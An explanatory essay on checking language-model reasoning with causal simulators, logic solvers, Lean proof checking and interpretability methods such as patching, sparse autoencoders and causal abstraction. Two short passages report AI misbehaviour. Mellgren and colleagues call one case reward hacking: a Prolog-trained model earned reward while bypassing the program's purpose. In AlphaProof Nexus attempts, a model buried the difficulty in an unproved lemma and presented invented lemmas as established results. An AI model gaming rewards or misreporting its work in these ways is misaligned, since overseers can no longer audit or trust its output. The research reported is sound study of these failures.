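Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026), in *CauSim*, used causal software to train a model instead of helping it answer. A language model wrote structural causal models as Python programs, adding one variable at a time up to ten. Running such a program gives the correct answer to any question about an intervention or a counterfactual. Real data never provide this for counterfactuals, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, attempted thousands of these questions, and the researchers trained it on the solutions that reached the right answer. All the variables in its training had nonsense names. The table shows accuracy in per cent on new programs:

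| Model | Nonsense variables | Medical variables |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.7 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.2 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, not trained on simulators | 25.8 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.5, not trained on simulators | 44.7 | 60.9 |

The improvement on medical variables is evidence that the model learned more than the vocabulary of its training questions. But it gained only about half as much on those variables, and the slightly larger and newer Qwen3-4B did better on the medical questions without this training. Astorga and colleagues say their results don't guarantee that a model has learned causal mechanisms that hold in every setting.

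The questions also included the complete program, so they tested whether a model could work through a given causal system, not whether it could discover one. Running the program would have answered every question correctly, while GPT-5.5 got more than half of the nonsense questions wrong. Where a correct program exists, running it is therefore much safer than relying on a model trained to imitate it.

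Writing the program is the harder part. The program is a simple causal world model, which represents how a system would respond to different actions. Astorga and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to turn the rules of a clinical stroke scale into such a program. It succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts when it added one variable at a time, and in 20 of 100 when it wrote the whole program at once. These rules were already explicit, whereas someone investigating a new treatment would first have to find out what causes what.

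### What the engine guarantees

Vaidya and colleagues prove that the answer to a yes-or-no question such as "Does treatment A raise the success rate by more than 3 points?" is correct if several conditions hold. The graph and probabilities must be correct, and every group must have some chance of receiving either treatment. The adjustment set must pass the backdoor criterion, and the reported effect must match the program's own calculation. The calculated effect must also be far enough from 3 points that a small numerical error couldn't change the answer. Of the 2,376 model solutions the researchers examined, none that met the conditions for the proposed solution was wrong.

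The estimated effect is 5.4 points with the right kidney-stone graph, so the answer is yes, but reversing the arrow changes the estimate to −4.6 points and the answer to no. Both answers could pass every check on the adjustment set and the arithmetic, because the program checks them against the graph it receives. The engine therefore guarantees that the estimate follows from the graph, the data and the statistical assumptions, but not that the graph is true or that the model reports the result correctly.

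A correct result also doesn't show that the model reasoned about causes when it drew the graph. The kidney-stone records appear in many textbooks, so a model could remember that stone size belongs in the adjustment and still make the opposite mistake with an unfamiliar table. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to filter out explanations that the model made up after reaching its answer. They turn each explanation into a program and keep it only if the program also works on similar questions. This tests whether the written method is general, but the model may have used a different method to reach its answer.

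If a doctor checks the arrows in the model's causal graph, it doesn't matter for that dataset how the model chose them. A hospital that ran thousands of analyses without this check would depend on the model to draw the right graph for treatments and records unlike those in its training data.

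## What do logic solvers and proof checkers add?

Causal engines handle the part of a causal question that follows exact rules. Other software does the same for logic and mathematics, and developers combine it with language models in three main ways. A puzzle shows how these ways differ. Ann, Ben and Carla sit in a row of three seats, with seat 1 on the left. Ann isn't in seat 1, and Ben sits directly left of Carla. Where is Ann?

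The model can translate the puzzle and leave the inference to a solver. It writes A ≠ 1, C = B + 1, and a rule that A, B and C are different numbers from 1 to 3. The solver goes through the six possible orders, finds that only Ben, Carla, Ann fits, and outputs A = 3. Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM, three systems from 2023, work this way. In LINC, the model translates the premises and the conclusion into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "all", "some", "and" and "not", and a theorem prover checks whether the conclusion follows. Logic-LM uses different formal languages for different kinds of problem. SatLM has the model describe the problem instead of listing steps for solving it.

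In Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo proposal, the model suggests a complete answer and a separate program accepts or rejects it. If the model suggests the order Ben, Ann, Carla, the program reports that Ben isn't next to Carla, and the model tries again with that report in its input. The program only needs to recognise a solution, not find one. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the best systems work partly because ordinary software often guides and verifies the model's outputs.

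The model can instead write a proof, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies each step. Ben can't be in seat 3, because Carla would have nowhere to sit. If he were in seat 2, Carla would be in seat 3 and Ann in seat 1, which the puzzle rules out. So Ben is in seat 1, Carla in seat 2 and Ann in seat 3. The proof shows that no other order fits, which an accepted suggestion does not show.

### Right about the wrong question

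All three arrangements need a correct formal statement of the problem, and ordinary sentences can be ambiguous. "All that glitters is not gold" has two possible translations:

$$\forall x\,(\text{glitters}(x) \rightarrow \neg\,\text{gold}(x)) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \neg\,\forall x\,(\text{glitters}(x) \rightarrow \text{gold}(x))$$

The formula on the left means that nothing glittering is gold. The one on the right means that some glittering things aren't gold, which is the point of the proverb. Suppose a user adds that a ring glitters and asks whether it is gold. A solver can prove from the formula on the left that it isn't, but can't prove either answer from the one on the right. If the model picks the formula on the left, the solver's proof will be valid, but the user will still get a wrong answer.

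A solver can detect a formula that breaks the rules of its language, but not a well-formed formula that means the wrong thing. In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, He and Wang (2025) had GPT-4o write programs in Prolog, a logic programming language, to solve GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with numbers of up to seven digits. When a program contained a syntax error, they returned the error message and let the model try again, up to ten times. Only 80 of the 1,319 problems ended up without a working program, but accuracy was 71.3%, so about 300 of the programs that ran, or 24%, gave a wrong answer. Prolog rarely gets the arithmetic wrong, so apart from any mistakes in the answer key, most of these errors probably came from the model mistranslating the problem.

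Checking the final answer tests the translation only indirectly, since a faulty translation can give the right answer by luck. Vaidya and colleagues tested translation into causal graphs directly, by comparing the models' graphs with correct ones. The models didn't produce an exact match for most of the texts, even the clearest ones.

He and Wang blame many of the failures on rules that people leave unstated. For example, people rarely need to be told that when plants absorb carbon dioxide, less of it remains in the air, but a solver can't draw that conclusion unless the model has written the rule down. Translations into Lean can go wrong in a similar way. *AIProver* (2026), a system for formalising research mathematics, gives its model a list of three mistakes that account for most failures. One is formalising an informal description of a mathematical notion instead of the notion itself.

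### When a solver helps

He and Wang also compared GPT-4o's written reasoning with programs it wrote for a solver, in Prolog or Python. The table shows accuracy in per cent, using the better of the two languages wherever they tried both:

| Task | Written reasoning | Solver, no example in the prompt | Solver, one example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K in reverse (find a missing input) | 90.3 | 87.6 | 87.8 |
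| GSM-Hard (large numbers) | 69.1 | 75.7 | 78.0 |
| Zebra puzzles | 28.2 | 38.1 | 71.7 |
| EntailmentBank | 81.8 | 27.4 | not reported |

Zebra puzzles are larger versions of the seating puzzle. Their clues determine who lives in which house, with which pet, and so on. With six houses and six features there are (6!)⁶ possible arrangements, or about 10¹⁷. A solver can guess a value and go back if it reaches a contradiction. GPT-4o tended to rely on direct deductions instead of trial and error, and its accuracy dropped quickly as the puzzles grew.

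Much of the gain came from the example in the prompt, which showed the model how to translate a puzzle sentence by sentence and leave all the inference to the solver. Without the example, GPT-4o tended to write programs that carried out a solution step by step, so the model still did part of the reasoning. Its Prolog programs then scored 28.9%, no better than written reasoning. Even with the example, accuracy in Python fell to 12.5% on puzzles with six houses and six features. Larger puzzles have more clues to mistranslate, though the search may also have run out of time.

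EntailmentBank tests whether a conclusion follows from facts in ordinary language, and GPT-4o scored 54 points lower there with a solver than with written reasoning. The comparison is a little unfair, because GPT-4o had no example of a good translation for this task. But a gap this large fits He and Wang's conclusion that solvers help when a problem needs a lot of search and little unstated knowledge. Solvers also help weaker models more. CodeLlama, with 13 billion parameters, solved 22.1% of GSM8K questions by written reasoning and 38.9% with a solver, while the solver lowered GPT-4o's score from 94.6% to 87.7%.

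These models date from 2024 or earlier, and reasoning models have since become much better at solving puzzles in text. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 still did much better on long problems with software than without it.

### Programs that leave out the reasoning

A user who sees a Prolog program can't be sure that Prolog did the reasoning. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) found that whether it did depends on the prompt and on what the model is rewarded for in training. They used reinforcement learning to teach a three-billion-parameter model to answer school mathematics questions with Prolog programs. They then tested it on 375 questions, allowing up to 20 attempts at each and stopping once a program produced a number.

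The most accurate version answered 89.87% of questions correctly, but only 1.60% of its programs passed a simple structure test, which required at least one rule besides the final one and at least one arithmetic constraint. It did most of its reasoning in ordinary text and used Prolog for the final calculation. For a question about a shop's profit, its program might contain only the last subtraction, without showing where the two numbers came from. Another version, which had to define every quantity in Prolog, passed the test 94.67% of the time but answered only 66.93% of questions correctly.

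Mellgren and colleagues call the first result reward hacking, meaning that the model earned its reward in a way that defeated the reward's purpose. They wanted the model to reason in Prolog, but a correct answer earned much the same reward wherever the model did its reasoning. They conclude that developers must trade accuracy against being able to audit the program.

Their own results suggest that developers can often get a model to put more of its reasoning into the program without losing much accuracy. In one version, the prompt asked the model to review its reasoning, and the reward also favoured structured programs. The model answered 87.73% of the questions correctly, and 91.47% of its programs passed the structure test. Passing doesn't prove that a program is good, because it can contain a rule and a constraint and still misrepresent the question.

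### Checking written steps with logic

Other systems apply a solver to an ordinary chain of thought. In VeriCoT, a 2025 method, a language model translates each step into first-order logic and identifies the premises the step relies on, which may come from the question, earlier steps or common sense. A solver then checks whether the step follows from those premises.

The inference "the lawn is wet, so it rained" is valid only with a premise such as "if the lawn is wet, it rained". Once that premise is written down, anyone can object that a sprinkler may have wet the lawn. The main benefit of the method is that it exposes such assumptions. The solver can't detect that the premise is false, so if nobody reads it, the step passes.

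The translation can also go wrong, as with any solver, and a chain of valid steps can still be unfaithful.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the best case for checking, because mathematicians can state a theorem exactly and largely agree on what counts as a proof. A Lean file contains a statement and a proof made of small steps called tactics. After each step, Lean shows the statements that still need proof, called goals. In the seating puzzle, the goal would be A = 3. Considering each of Ben's possible seats replaces it with three smaller goals, and simple arithmetic proves each one. The proof is complete when no goals remain. Someone working on a proof can skip a goal by typing "sorry", so a finished proof must not contain that word. A small program called the kernel does the final check, so a reader has to trust the kernel but not whoever wrote the proof.

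Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, described in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026), uses Lean to search for proofs of open problems. The system starts from a Lean file that states the theorem and has "sorry" in place of a proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the proof, Lean tries to compile it, and any error message goes back to the model for the next attempt. A separate program checks that the model hasn't changed the theorem. The full version also ranks competing attempts and can pass individual goals to AlphaProof, a system trained to prove theorems in Lean.

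The system solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per solved problem. Two of them had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A simpler version, with only the model and Lean's feedback, later solved the same nine Erdős problems, but cost more on the hardest ones.

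A success rate of 2.5% would be of little use if experts had to read hundreds of wrong proofs to find the nine right ones, but Lean rejected the wrong ones automatically. Some of them might have fooled a referee if they had been written as ordinary proofs. In failed attempts, Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the model often put the whole difficulty into a single unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when the prompt told it not to. In other attempts, the model relied on lemmas that it had made up but described as established results.

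Lean can't check whether the formal theorem is the one people wanted to prove. One Erdős problem is whether the sums of two numbers, one written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the other with only those digits in base 4, have positive density among the whole numbers. If the share of numbers up to N that belong to a set approaches a limit as N grows, that limit is the set's natural density. If the share keeps fluctuating, the set has only a lower and an upper density. The system first found a proof about natural density. Experts then decided that the problem should be about lower density and corrected the statement. The system solved that version too, by proving that the lower density is zero.

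A language model wrote the formal statements for the number sequences. Before attempting each conjecture, the system had to prove that the formal definition of the sequence gave the right first few terms. This check would catch a wrong definition but not a mistake in the conjecture, so people also reviewed the statements.

A proof checker leaves much less for people to check. In *Dead ends in square-free digit walks* (2026), the company Axiom Math published the statement of a theorem and its proof in separate Lean files. A mathematician who wants to know whether the theorem is true can read the short statement file closely and let Lean check the long proof file.

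### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof could contain issues. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

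*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs. This is weak evidence that Lean catches errors, because all three withdrawals followed from one mistake. More than half the main results had no formal proof, so a single mistake was likely to be among them even if Lean made no difference.

A formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, with both a paper and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and finds that they differ. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different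 bound from the paper's, by a different argument.

A simpler example of theirs shows how this can happen. They gave GPT-6 Astra the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, along with a faulty proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the expression is 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead. Lean accepted the resulting proof, which was valid, but the original argument was still wrong.

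Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code doesn't verify OpenAI's written proof, but they don't say whether that proof is correct. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch between the code and the written proof matters little to anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it is more serious for mathematicians who want to build on the paper's lemmas.

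Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop), which no program can solve. No software can therefore guarantee a faithful translation of every text, so people will still have to check some translations. But the result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't show that a model will often mistranslate ordinary theorems.

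### What a checked proof settles

If Lean accepts a proof and the formal statement correctly expresses the intended theorem, the theorem is true, even if the model found the proof by adapting an old argument, completing a familiar pattern or trying steps at random. This is the clearest case in which a user can ignore the model's internal process, including whether it was reasoning.

How a proof was produced affects what people can conclude about the model. OpenAI told reporters that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. A Lean file contains the finished proof but no record of failed attempts, human help or material the model had seen.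 People also can't tell from the file how the model will do on the next problem.

Verifying a theorem also doesn't guarantee an explanation that mathematicians can follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a colleague tried to read one of OpenAI's papers on a favourite problem and found it unintelligible.

Most everyday questions have no such checker, because a checker needs an exact statement, agreed premises and a conclusion that follows from them with certainty. "Should I take this job?" has no exact statement. A lawyer can precisely state the question of whether a contract clause is enforceable, but the two sides often disagree about the premises. In the wet lawn example, everyone may agree on the facts, but rain is still only the most likely explanation, so a proof checker would reject that conclusion even when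 it was sensible.

Software can check parts of such questions. It can confirm that the salary covers the rent, find the train times, or run a program on test cases, though passing those tests doesn't show that the program works on every input. The rest depends on judgement. If a model advises someone to take the job, no checker can confirm that it gave the right weight to the longer commute.

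## How can researchers test what computation a model performs?

When no checker can confirm an answer, a user has to rely on the process that produced it. Behavioural tests and written steps give only indirect evidence about that process, so researchers also examine the network itself. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, point out that a neural network is a closed system in which researchers can record and change any value. Unlike doctors working with hospital records, researchers don't face the problem of unrecorded variables.

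Researchers struggle to tell what a model's internal numbers, called activations, mean. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in each layer produces at least 131,072 activations for every token of "47 + 38 =", and none of them has a label such as "carry the 1".

### Probes: is the information there?

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents the carry when it adds two-digit numbers. They run the model on thousands of sums, save the activations at one layer and token, and label each saved list "carry" or "no carry". They then train a simple classifier, called a probe, on most of the examples and test it on the rest. A linear probe calculates a score for each label:

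$$\text{scores} = Wh + b$$

Here h is the list of activations. Training adjusts W and b, while the model's own parameters stay fixed. If the probe does well on new sums, the activations contain the information.

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) trained probes on activations at the full stop of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef." The probes identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy in every language model tested.

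Finding information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the output. For example, a network could copy a number to a place that no later layer reads from. Larger models can also fail to use information they represent. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA-2 models reliably recalled the fact that links the two halves of a question but often failed to apply it.

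The probe may also do part of the computation itself. Suppose the activations contain only the last digits of the two numbers being added, 7 and 8. A linear probe can add them and check whether the total is above 9.5, so it could predict the carry perfectly even if the network never computed it. A failed probe is hard to interpret too, because the information may be in another layer or in a form that a linear classifier can't extract.

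### Activation patching: does the information affect the answer?

Researchers can test whether an activation affects a model's output by changing the activation and observing the output. In activation patching, they replace it with an activation from another run of the same model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual three runs. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researchers save its activations. In the corrupted run, it reads "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run, it reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researchers replace one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run.

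They then compare the model's scores for "Paris" and "Rome" before it turns them into probabilities. Suppose Paris scores 4.0 points higher than Rome in the clean run, 2.0 points lower in the corrupted run and 2.5 points higher in the patched run. The fraction of the difference recovered is

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2.5 + 2.0}{4.0 + 2.0} = 0.75$$

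A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that values outside this range are possible, for example if a patch makes the model favour Rome even more strongly than the corrupted prompt does.

The 0.75 includes contributions from earlier layers, because in the clean run the model calculated the component's activation from the clean activations in those layers. Several components in a row could each recover 0.75, so the figure doesn't mean that this component performs three-quarters of the computation.

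The result also depends on how the two prompts differ. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a prompt about Angela Merkel, with the answer "Germany", and one about Joe Biden, with the answer "America". Patching between them can find the components that distinguish the two leaders, but it will miss those that make the model answer with a country, because they do the same thing in both runs.

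Researchers can insert activations from a clean run into a corrupted run to test whether those activations are sufficient to restore the answer. They can also insert corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the activations they replace were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt is two random words, restoring only the copying component doesn't restore the answer, because "Peace" is still missing. But corrupting that component in the clean run removes the answer, so the component is necessary but not sufficient.

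If two components can each produce the answer alone, restoring either one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one has no effect because the other takes over. Real networks contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components made up for about 70% of the effect of a disabled one, so an important component can look unimportant when researchers disable it.

Zhang and Nanda found that the method of corruption matters too. They either replaced "Eiffel Tower" with another landmark or added random noise to the numbers that represent it. In tests of factual recall with GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which earlier research had taken as the place where the model recalls facts. The peak was hardly visible when they replaced the words instead. They suspect that noise disrupts the network by creating activations that ordinary text never produces.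 *reward-lens* (2026) warns that patching in general can create such activations, especially when researchers set activations to zero.

Patching one component at a time can also miss a computation spread over many. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) took activations from a small model's run with a chain of thought and inserted them into a run where the same model answered directly. Patching a single attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) made no meaningful difference, but patching a selected group together moved the output closer to the one produced with a chain of thought.

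Random activations didn't have this effect. Activations from a different problem had a weaker effect, so the patches probably transferred, in part, a general way of answering rather than the solution to a particular problem. Patching in this direction tests only whether the activations are sufficient to produce the effect, so Dura and colleagues also set the selected heads to zero, which disrupted the model's answers.

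### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders: what are the parts?

Attention heads and layers do many things at once, and even a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the activations that correspond to recognisable properties.

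A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train to find such directions. Its encoder turns a saved activation into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list. Each number in the list says how strongly one feature is active. Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, give the usual training objective:

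$$L = L_{\text{reconstruction}} + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises differences between the reconstructed activation and the original. In the second, h is the list of feature strengths, and the double bars mean the sum of their absolute values. A larger λ increases the penalty for using many features, so fewer are active, but the reconstruction gets worse.

Once researchers have the features, they can patch them one by one or in groups. Chen and colleagues copied features from runs with step-by-step examples in the prompt into runs with only the question. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, this made the correct answer more probable. They also copied randomly chosen features for comparison, and concluded that the useful information was spread widely rather than confined to the features that differed most between runs. But only one of the prompts contained solved examples,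 so some of the copied features may represent the examples' format rather than reasoning.

The autoencoder's features come without labels, so researchers usually label each one by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. This can be misleading. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at first thought that one feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku represented sums ending in 5. When they tested it on every sum of two numbers below 100, they found that it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Researchers can't test most concepts this completely.

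Features can also be more specific than the concept researchers care about. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve. Increasing the number of features tended to make each one more specific.

Researchers have used transcoders instead of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation from itself, so it describes the network's state at one point. A transcoder predicts the output of part of a layer from that part's input, so it can replace a step of the computation. Training penalizes each of them for inaccurate output and for using many features.

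In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 22%, so it left a substantial part of the activations unexplained.

### Attribution graphs: how do the parts interact?

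An attribution graph shows how the active features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues first made a replacement model. They kept the attention part of each layer but replaced the part that transforms attention's result with the transcoder's features. For a small test model with 18 layers, the replacement's most probable next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts.

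Half isn't enough to explain a particular answer, so they adjusted the replacement model for each prompt. They recorded the original model's activations and added an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction was wrong, equal to the part it had missed. They also fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, at their values in the original run. With these patterns and some scaling factors fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

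$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here a_s is how active the source feature is, and w is the strength of its connection to the target. If a feature has an activation of 2.0 and a connection strength of 1.5, it contributes 3.0 to the target's input. The contributions from all sources add up to the total input, which determines whether the target becomes active.

The graph's nodes are the tokens in the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues removed those with little influence on the answer and grouped similar features by hand. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph for this prompt contains a path from each of the last three words, through features for writing that word's first letter, to the answer.

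The error terms guarantee that the adjusted replacement gives the same output as the original model on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the graph is correct. Researchers have to test the graph by changing features in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for "Digital" or "Analytics", the features for writing "DA" changed, as expected from the graph. Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second feature when the first was switched off. But the predictions were much less accurate many layers after a change. In their case studies, the researchers also usually reported results for the layers where the change had the greatest effect.

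The error terms have no inputs in the graph, so researchers can't trace a path back through them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a scrambled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph didn't show what had led the model to refuse.

Fixing the attention patterns also means that the graph shows what information attention moved, but not why. In one example, the model had to choose the year the Second World War ended, and correctly answered "B", the option for 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that was active on the correct option, but it did not show how the model identified that option as correct, because that step took place in attention.

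Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, even when the absence of a feature caused the answer. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. Outsiders can't use the method on a model whose parameters are secret, but Anthropic released software for making the graphs with public-parameter models, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

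### Causal abstraction: does the network follow an algorithm?

With causal abstraction, researchers start from a proposed algorithm and test whether parts of the network correspond to its variables. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. To test this, researchers choose a location in the network that might hold S and carry out an interchange:

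1. They run the network on 4 + 5 + 6 and save the activations at that location.
2. They run it on 1 + 2 + 3, but replace the activations there with the saved ones.
3. They compare the answer with what the algorithm would give after the same change. S is now 4 + 5 = 9 and c is still 3, so the answer should be 12.

Other answers would show that the hypothesis is wrong for that location. If the answer is still 6, the network isn't using anything there that differs between the two sums. If it is 15, the location probably holds the complete total. But 12 doesn't prove the hypothesis, because a location holding b + c would also give 12 (1 + 5 + 6). A second test, with activations from 2 + 4 + 7, distinguishes these cases:

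| What the location holds | 1 + 2 + 3 with activations from 4 + 5 + 6 | 1 + 2 + 3 with activations from 2 + 4 + 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 7 |
| c | 9 | 10 |
| a + b | 12 | 9 |
| b + c | 12 | 12 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 13 |

Researchers therefore repeat the interchange on many pairs of sums. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer after the same interchange:

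$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,x') \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\, N_{L \leftarrow x'}(x) = M_{S \leftarrow x'}(x) \,\big]$$

D is the set of pairs. N is the network's answer to x when location L has its activations from x′, and M is the algorithm's answer to x when S has its value from x′. The expression in brackets counts as 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. With three numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 sums and a million pairs, and a computer can check every pair. For most language tasks, researchers can only test a sample of the pairs.

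The sample should include many pairs for which the interchange ought to change the answer. If the answer should stay the same in half the pairs, a location that has no effect on the answer will still score 50%.

### Finding the right location

A variable may be spread over several neurons, so a failed interchange can mean that the researchers looked in the wrong place. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two neurons. The network receives two inputs, each true or false, and has to answer "true" only if both are true. It does this perfectly by adding its two neurons' activations and answering "true" if the total is above 1.8.

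For the inputs false and true, the neurons' activations are −0.34 and 0.94. For true and true, they are 0.60 and 1.28. If the first neuron represents the first input, inserting 0.60 into the first case should have the same effect as making both inputs true, and the output should change to "true". But the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false".

The hypothesis fails because each neuron holds a mixture of the two inputs. If the researchers plot the two activations as a point on a graph and rotate the axes by 20 degrees, each new axis represents exactly one input. Interchanges along those axes always give the answer the algorithm predicts.

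In a large network, researchers can't try every rotation by hand. Distributed alignment search, introduced in the same paper, finds one by gradually adjusting the axes so that the network's answers after an interchange match the algorithm's as often as possible. The main worry is that a flexible search can find directions that produce the predicted answers but that the network doesn't normally use. According to Chen and colleagues, one group warned that such experiments can create an illusion of understanding, and another replied that the effect is natural when a network spreads information over many neurons.

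### What a high score leaves open

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested the three-number hypothesis on GPT-2 small, which they had trained to add numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. In the middle layers, a + b fitted better than the other partial sums, but only some of the interchanges gave the predicted answer. The model didn't seem to compute a + b at any single point in the network for all inputs.

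The hypothesis that a location holds the complete total scored 100% in every layer, even early ones where the network hadn't added anything yet. An interchange that replaces everything affecting the answer will always produce the other sum's answer. A perfect score is therefore informative only if the hypothesis specifies some intermediate structure. Pîslar and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a hypothesis that specifies more structure can be wrong in more ways.

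A location can also pass the test for a + b if it holds a and b separately. Inserting 4 and 5 gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, whether or not the network has already added them. The 2023 study found a case of this in a model that judged whether one sentence implied another. The sentences differed by one word, such as "dog" and "mammal", and the hypothesis that a location held the relation between the two words scored 100%. Further tests showed that the location held the words themselves. In a different network, which compared pairs of objects, the researchers couldn't split the representation this way, which is better evidence that the network had computed the relation.

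### What a complete demonstration would require

To show that a model adds 47 and 38 by carrying, researchers would have to establish four things.

To test whether a model adds by carrying, researchers would need to find the intermediate values. If the right-hand column is 7 plus 8, carrying produces two such values, the digit 5 and the carried 1. Probes or features can suggest where the network represents them, but a further test must show that the network represents the carry itself rather than just storing the 7 and 8 side by side.

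They would also need to show that the network uses these values. If they replace the carry with the one from 41 + 38, which is 0, and leave everything else alone, the answer should change from 85 to 75.

The values must then combine as they do in the algorithm. When adding 47 + 38 by carrying, the 7 affects the tens digit only through the carry. If researchers change the 7 to a 1 but keep the carry at 1, the answer should be 89, although 41 + 38 is 79. A network that used the rules of thumb from the first section would instead represent "ends in 5" and "between 80 and 88", and inserting the range from 57 + 38, which is 90 to 98, would change its answer from 85 to 95.

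To show that the values combine in this way, researchers also have to rule out contributions from elsewhere in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend replacing the activations of every component outside the proposed circuit and confirming that the model still behaves as before. All of these tests require an algorithm to compare the network with. Nobody can write an algorithm for deciding whether to take a job, so researchers could find and change individual influences on the model's advice but couldn't test whether the model had combined them correctly.

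Finally, the results must also hold on inputs that the researchers didn't use to find the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching experiments support conclusions only about the kinds of prompt they cover. A network might carry when adding numbers below 100 but use another method for 4,726 + 3,815, where a general procedure would carry from both the ones and the hundreds columns.

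## What has been found inside models: algorithms, shortcuts or both?

The tests in the previous section work best when researchers already know an algorithm that could solve the task, so some of the most detailed findings about the inside of neural networks concern arithmetic. Researchers have found that networks add quite reliably using methods that schools don't teach.

### How networks add

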